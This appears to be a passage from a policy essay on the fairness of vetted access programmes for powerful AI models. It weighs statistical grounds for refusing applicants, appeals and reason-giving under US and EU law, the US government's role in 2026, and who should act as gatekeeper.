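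Judith Jarvis Thomson's explanation in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) is that a court needs evidence causally connected to what the defendant did. In one of her examples, a taxi runs a woman off the road at night, and the only evidence about whose taxi it was is that one company owns six of the ten cabs in town. That statistic has no causal connection to the accident. If a witness says the cab was red, the cab's color helps explain the testimony. Thomson also pointed out that you tear up your lottery ticket when you hear that another one has won, but not when you hear that a million more people have bought tickets.

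Another explanation is what Meyerson, following John Maynard Keynes and L. Jonathan Cohen, calls the weight of evidence. The 96% probability of guilt rests on a single fact, so one further fact could lower it sharply, such as the accused prisoner being 80 years old and frail. A probability based on many independent facts is harder to change. The defendant also cannot challenge the arithmetic of 24 out of 25 the way he could challenge a witness's eyesight.

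All predictions face a version of this problem, because something that hasn't happened yet can't have left any evidence. Meyerson points out that expert judgement doesn't avoid it. A psychiatrist who calls a patient dangerous is comparing the patient to others the psychiatrist has known, and a reviewer who feels uneasy about an application is comparing the applicant to others in the same way. Replacing a formula with a human reviewer may be wise for other reasons, but the developer would still be judging people by what others have done.

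Even so, some evidence about the future is more individual than other evidence. An applicant's message planning an attack on a particular company is connected to the attack, because the same intention explains both. The applicant's nationality or the age of their firm has no such connection. Thomson's distinction gives a developer a reason to rely on past conduct where it can, and to be wary of refusing people solely because of the categories they belong to.

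It doesn't follow that refusing people on statistical grounds is always wrong, because Thomson was asking when a court may hold someone liable for something that has already happened. A court that convicts a defendant declares that they did it, but a developer can refuse an applicant without declaring anything about them. Declaring them dangerous would be absurd, since nearly all of those refused are harmless. The developer can honestly tell them that it couldn't establish a low enough risk. Blood banks turn away donors on statistical grounds without accusing them of being ill. The difference between refusal and conviction disappears if the developer describes refused applicants as threats, or if employers and other developers learn of a refusal and treat it as a finding of guilt.

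Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *"We Are All Different"* (2011) argues that you treat someone as an individual when you use all the relevant information you could reasonably obtain, including statistics. A right to be treated as an individual can't be a right not to be judged by statistics, he says, since nearly everything we know about people depends on generalisations. A developer that rejects an eleven-month-old firm without looking at its long list of reported vulnerabilities fails this test, but would pass if it had read everything and the firm's age still affected the estimated risk.

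This account is practical but permissive. A developer could satisfy it and still count an applicant's race against them, if race correlated with misuse after the developer had considered everything else. Meyerson would object that such generalisations, even when accurate, stigmatise groups that have often suffered from false ones. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson has proposed a different standard. He holds that treating people as individuals means paying proper attention to how they have used their freedom to shape their lives, and not treating their future choices as settled by their group. On this view, ten years of responsible disclosure should count for a lot, because the applicant chose it.

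Treating people as individuals can also be intrusive. To learn more about applicants, a developer might ask for their medical records, their private messages or interviews with former colleagues. Someone who only wants a tool for work may prefer that the developer judge them by a few crude facts. This is a reason to let applicants volunteer more evidence after a doubtful result, rather than demanding it from everyone at the start.

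### Grounds an applicant can change

People generally find it easier to accept a refusal when they can do something about it. The table compares some possible grounds.

| Ground for refusal | Can the applicant change it? | Did the applicant choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Rarely | Usually not |
| Earlier misuse of a model | No | Yes |
| A company less than a year old | By waiting | Partly |
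| No security certificate | By passing an exam | Partly |
| Weak account security | Quickly | Yes |

A refusal based on something the applicant can change leaves them a route to approval, which answers part of the complaint about autonomy. It may also improve behaviour. If a developer refuses firms with weak security and tells them why, some will strengthen it, and their accounts will be harder to steal.

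People can be responsible for facts about themselves that they can no longer change. Someone who once tried to write ransomware can't undo the attempt, but they could have avoided it, so refusing them on this ground respects their choices in a way that refusing a whole nationality doesn't. A permanent refusal would be harsh, however. Someone who misused a model at 17 may have changed by 30, and a developer that eventually stops counting old misconduct gives people a reason to reform.

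Requirements that applicants can work to meet, such as waiting a year or passing an exam, are fairer but can be less accurate, because harmful applicants can meet them too. Facts that applicants cannot change are harder to fake, but they are useful only if they predict misuse.

Even a large difference between groups may predict very little about an individual. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state showed that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women the same age. Young men were about 11 times as likely to have been arrested, yet 98% of them had not been. The Court struck down the law because sex was such a weak indicator of who would drink and drive. The constitutional rule doesn't bind private companies, but its reasoning applies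 well to vetted access. If 4 in 10,000 applicants from one country would misuse a capability, compared with 1 in 10,000 from another, a developer that refuses everyone from the first country turns away 9,996 harmless people for every four harmful ones.

That calculation alone doesn't rule out the refusal, because the approval rule can recommend refusing when the harm is severe enough. Someone who accepts Meyerson's argument would demand a stronger justification. She draws on the practice of American courts, which require laws that classify people by race or sex to serve a more important purpose than other laws and to fit that purpose more closely. Applied to nationality, this would mean a developer should first show that it can't get the same protection by examining each applicant's employer, record and security.

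### Restricting everyone equally

A developer could avoid judging anyone by treating all users alike. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Users didn't have to prove they were trustworthy, and none could complain that a competitor had received a capability they had been refused.

Equal rules can still have unequal effects. The blocks on Fable 5 barely affected most people, while virologists lost a tool for their daily work. Closing a capability to everyone also burdens far more harmless people than vetting does. In the illustration, it would raise the number of harmless people refused from 4,999 to 99,980. With supervision, the benefit lost would far exceed the harm prevented. The 4,999 people who would have been refused anyway would gain only the knowledge that others had been refused too. Oklahoma could likewise have treated the sexes equally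 by making women wait until 21, which would not have helped young men.

People who failed the check might still have a reason to prefer that everyone be refused. A testing firm that loses access along with all its rivals keeps its customers, and nobody has marked it as a risk. This reason is strongest when the capability mainly helps users compete with one another. But if it mainly helps them repair software that millions of people use, the public has a strong interest in giving at least some of them access.

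When the potential harm is larger and a harmful approval costs $1 billion, the approval rule already refuses everyone, so equal restriction is both fairer and cheaper. This fits Marshall and colleagues' proposal to close the most dangerous biology to nearly everyone, since few people need it for legitimate work.

For less dangerous capabilities, a developer can impose some burdens equally without denying everyone the capability. It can monitor all approved users in the same way and choose some accounts for audit at random. If it lacks the reviewers or computing power to admit everyone who passes, it can first admit the applicants whose work protects the most people, then choose among the rest by lottery. A lottery gives an unknown applicant the same chance as a famous company, and those who lose are not being judged on their character.

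## Reasons, appeals and who decides

Some of a developer's refusals will be mistakes, and often only the applicant can notice them. To get a mistake corrected, an honest applicant must learn what went wrong and explain it to someone who can change the decision.

### What a refused applicant gets today

Anthropic emails applicants to its Cyber Verification Program a decision or a request for more information. The only remedy for a refusal listed on the programme's current page is to reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Applicants can download a copy of their application, but Anthropic does not promise them reasons or mention an appeal.

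Before Anthropic introduced the three tiers in October 2026, its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* had an "Appeals" section with a form for people who thought Anthropic had wrongly declined them. An early October version of the programme page dropped that section but listed five general grounds on which Anthropic might refuse an organisation. The current page has neither. Anthropic may still explain some refusals by email or reconsider them on request, but applicants can't count on either.

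People with other problems have clearer routes to a review. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email sent to a customer in September, includes a form for reporting when the safeguards have blocked work that the approval covers. Staff then review the specific block. Applicants who repeatedly fail the identity check can ask Anthropic to look at their case, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, and banned users have an appeal form. But Anthropic's published procedures don't provide for a review of a judgement that a security firm is ineligible.

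OpenAI lists the factors it weighs for Daybreak and warns that approval "is not automatic", but doesn't mention giving reasons or allowing an appeal after a refusal. In the community forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, OpenAI's support service told an individual user that it could not override a failed verification or explain the result. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reports having Daybreak Blue for over a month, losing it through a technical fault, reapplying as instructed, and then being found ineligible. Support said it could not restore the earlier approval. These threads don't show how common such cases are, because people whose problems get solved have less reason to post. But the support replies suggest that the ordinary support route can't correct a mistake.

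Anthropic and OpenAI also reserve "sole discretion" to withdraw access. Anthropic ties this to breaches of its policies, but OpenAI's cybersecurity and biology terms allow any action it considers necessary to preserve "the safety, security and integrity of the Services or its business". The phrase "or its business" could cover a customer who had become a commercial problem without misusing anything.

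A developer needs the power to cut off a suspected attacker within minutes, before hearing the user's side. This justifies suspending access before making a decision, but not skipping the decision altogether. Neither company's clause promises that a decision will follow a suspension.

### What American courts have required

The no-fly list is a close parallel, because the US government uses it to restrict people for what they might do, on evidence it wants to keep secret. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), 13 US citizens and permanent residents challenged the list after airlines refused to let them board. They had complained through the official process, but the government neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list, and gave no reasons.

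The federal court in Oregon weighed what the travellers stood to lose, how likely the process was to make mistakes and how far better procedures would reduce them, and the government's interest in security. It found the process inadequate because a traveller who didn't know the accusation couldn't rebut it, and a judge reviewing the case later would see only the government's side. The court ordered the government to give travellers notice, reasons detailed enough to answer, and a chance to submit evidence. To protect secrets, officials could provide an unclassified summary or show the material to a lawyer with a security clearance.

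Later that year, the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list. It also changed its procedures, but it could still withhold some reasons. A federal appeals court upheld the new procedures in 2019, so *Latif* didn't establish a right to see everything.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) allowed more secrecy. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after the COMPAS software rated him a high risk. He argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court disagreed, partly because he could see the score and check the answers behind it. But it said that a score must not determine a sentence. It also required written warnings to judges about the secrecy of the formula, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin, and research suggesting that such tools may rate too many minority offenders as high risk. Warnings are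 a weak protection if a judge can't tell how much to discount the score. One of the judges complained that the court had struggled to find out how COMPAS worked.

Neither case gives an applicant a claim against OpenAI or Anthropic, because the constitutional right to due process restrains governments, not private companies. *Latif* becomes relevant if a government official makes the decision, but the applicant would still have to show that they lost something the Constitution protects. The travellers in *Latif* could point to their freedom to travel and their reputations. A firm denied early use of a model would have a harder case, unless officials had publicly called it untrustworthy. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies.

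American law otherwise leaves a developer largely free to choose its customers. Exceptions include a federal civil rights law that forbids refusing a contract because of someone's race, and competition law, which occasionally requires a dominant company to deal with a rival.

### What European law could reach

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can bind a private developer, including an American one that offers its service to people in the EU. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents. It must then let the person reach a human, give their point of view and contest the result.

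The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 made it harder for a developer to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click the final button. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a person's score, and a bank then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an outside company that scored applicants for an AI developer could be making the decision if the developer nearly always followed its score.

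The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 2025 concerned what a person must be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had produced the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

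These rulings would help some refused applicants. An independent bug hunter in Berlin whose income depends on access could argue that an automated refusal affects her significantly, while a hobbyist would find that harder to show. If OpenAI rejected her automatically and nobody could override the result, the rejection would be hard to reconcile with Article 22. OpenAI has said it wants to automate these processes over time, so more decisions may fall under the article. But the GDPR doesn't give anyone a right to be approved, and because it protects people, not companies, it offers little to a testing firm refused Red Team Access.

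Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. A developer that used a model to predict which applicants would become hackers from their ages, nationalities and writing styles would, at first sight, be close to this description, and the text of the ban isn't limited to the police.

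The European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban more narrowly. They apply it to private companies mainly when those companies act for the police or have a legal duty to assess the risk of particular crimes. A company that profiles customers in the ordinary course of protecting its own business is generally outside the ban. But courts don't have to follow the guidelines, and a developer that profiles users solely to predict crime might not count as doing so incidentally. The developer could avoid the ban by relying on verified facts about a user's conduct, such as an earlier attempt to write ransomware, and having a person assess them.

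### The US government's part in 2026

In 2026, the US government began to influence who could use the most capable models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It asks companies to share new frontier models voluntarily for up to 30 days before a wider release and to help the administration "select trusted partners" for early access, according to Scientific American. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the threshold that determines which models the order covers is classified. The order disclaims any power to create a licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without Congress or an existing statute to rely on.

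On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and barred foreign nationals from using them. The administration was worried about Chinese access and a possible jailbreak. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities can comply only by cutting everyone off, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 entirely, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The models returned on 1 July.

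OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but at the government's request it opened the model only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes these partners as entities that the federal government had vetted. But OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, in a statement quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico, as cited by PYMNTS. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release.

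On 17 July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were deciding which companies could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice through their own programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. Quartz (2026) describes the new programme, Gold Eagle, as a central body with authority over which partners get new models. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases by private companies.

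Anthropic's own pages partly support this account. The company reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government and says it is working with officials to make more organisations eligible. But its two-day target for Defense Access leaves little time for officials to approve each person. Government approval therefore probably matters most for the newest models and the highest tier.

The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes "trusted partner" status as highly sought after and the programme as confusing to outsiders. The Information's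 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. A company left off the list therefore has no published criteria to meet.

Commentators with different politics have called this a licensing system in practice. One is Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article and works for a think tank that often opposes the administration. *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group much closer to the political right. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, but wants Congress to allow this only with public disclosure and court review. If courts decide that the First Amendment protects what models write, a licensing scheme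 may need such safeguards anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide promptly, justify any ban and submit to quick judicial review.

### Giving reasons without coaching attackers

A developer has a better argument for secrecy than most lenders do, because a detailed explanation also helps dishonest applicants. A criminal who learns that a fake company was rejected because its website was three weeks old will use an older website for the next one. The EU's court suggested explaining what would have changed the result, which is the most useful kind of explanation for both an honest applicant and an attacker.

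Allowing people to reapply without telling them why they were refused can let more harmful users through. In the illustration with 100,000 applicants, suppose everyone refused may try twice more, and that the test's mistakes are independent each time. The number of harmless people refused falls from 4,999 to about 12, but the average number of harmful approvals rises from 2 to 5.4. The people admitted on a second or third attempt have a risk of about 69 in 100,000, nearly seven times the limit for supervised users, because they passed by repeating the test without providing new evidence. If the mistakes are not independent, an honest person with the wrong document will fail all three times for the same reason and never learn what it was.

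Reapplying is therefore most useful when applicants add new evidence, and they need some explanation of the refusal to know what to add. How much the developer can safely tell them depends on why it refused.

- If the applicant failed a published requirement, such as having two certified testers, the developer should name it. An attacker can already read the requirement.
- If a document was unreadable, out of date or in the wrong name, the developer should identify the document. This helps a forger a little, but an honest applicant can't fix the problem without knowing about it.
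- If the developer has linked the applicant to a banned account, it could say that it has concerns about past conduct and invite a response. Explaining how it found the link would teach the applicant to hide it.
- If the evidence comes from an intelligence agency or another customer's confidential report, an independent reviewer could see the whole file and tell the applicant only whether the refusal was justified.

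American lenders must tell people the main reasons for refusing them credit but needn't disclose the scoring formula. The stakes are higher for AI access. In the supervised illustration, one harmful approval cancels the benefit of about 10,000 harmless ones, so a hint that lets in even one more attacker could do more harm than good, even counting all the honest people it helps. This is a reason to keep detection methods secret, but not to hide from a firm that it uploaded an expired certificate.

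Developers can also make repeated applications less useful for probing the system. They could link each new application to the previous ones, ask what has changed, and send a third attempt to a more experienced reviewer. Limiting attempts without new evidence would keep attackers from relying on luck, as long as the identity check stops them from reapplying under another name.

### Choosing a gatekeeper

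Reasons and appeals are worth much less if the decision-maker has an interest in the outcome. There are four main candidates for the role.

| Gatekeeper | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and sees how people use it | Sells access and its own security products | Mostly contracts and reputation | Its own models |
| Government | Has intelligence on hostile groups | May favour allies or punish critics | Courts and legislature, if the rules are public | All developers under its jurisdiction |
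| Professional body | Knows practitioners' skills and conduct | Members may want to keep out competitors | Members, disciplinary rules and sometimes courts | One profession, often across borders |
| Independent verifier | Knows documents and fraud | Depends on developers' fees | Contracts, and the GDPR in Europe | Several developers at once |

Developers know most about what a capability can do, and they can compare an applicant's promises with later use. But they also sell to the security industry and compete with it. OpenAI has its own suite of security products, Daybreak, and Anthropic sells Claude Security. Anthropic also approves each client service separately and isn't yet accepting applications from security companies for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. Developers can therefore influence which security companies succeed. There is no public evidence that either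 company has refused a competitor to protect its own sales, but without reasons or refusal figures, an outsider couldn't tell if one had.

OpenAI has said that it does not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and that it wants "clear, objective criteria". An age limit or a passport check is clear and objective. Another of its criteria, the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, is not, because someone has to judge how much each applicant contributes. Preferring applicants who protect more people can be sensible, but a famous company can demonstrate its importance more easily than a two-person firm that protects rural hospitals. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing how it measures applicants' contributions.

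OpenAI also plans to reach defenders through intermediaries such as industry bodies and managed security providers, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. These organisations may know a small hospital or water company that OpenAI has never heard of. But an intermediary that sells security services has the same conflict of interest as OpenAI.

A government may know that an apparently ordinary company works for a foreign intelligence service, and it can apply one rule to every developer in its territory. It can also abuse its power over access. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a model before an election and withholding it from the other. The dispute with Anthropic makes this worry less hypothetical. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal court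 in California found that one government measure against the company was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech, although an appeals court upheld a parallel measure. Foreign applicants have even less influence over American officials. European governments have joined a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains, yet Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concludes that allies will be trusted partners only in some cases.

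Professional bodies can discipline members, so they have evidence of conduct that a certificate doesn't provide. Their weakness is that established practitioners may run them. In 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which consisted mostly of practising dentists and had ordered non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. A body of established testing firms could similarly come to see every newcomer as a danger. Biology and cybersecurity would also need separate bodies.

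An independent verifier could check an applicant once for several developers, which would save small firms a lot of paperwork and stop a banned user from moving to another company. But one mistake would shut an honest applicant out of all of those developers' systems. A verifier paid by developers may also lean towards refusal if the developers complain about harmful approvals but never hear about the harmless people it turned away.

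No single party is well suited to the whole job, but several can divide it. A verifier can establish identity, and professional bodies can vouch for skill and conduct. The government can publish a list of legal prohibitions and warn developers about particular applicants, and a court can examine the evidence. The developer can decide which capabilities need protection and supervise their use, but it should not make the final decision on its own refusals, especially when the applicant is a competitor.

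Companies have accepted outside review before. In 2020, Meta set up an Oversight Board and agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. The board hears only a tiny share of the appeals it receives, because Meta removes millions of posts. Vetted access involves far fewer decisions. If a tenth of the roughly 5,000 people refused in the illustration appealed and each case took two hours, the reviews would take about 1,000 hours, or around seven months of one person's work.
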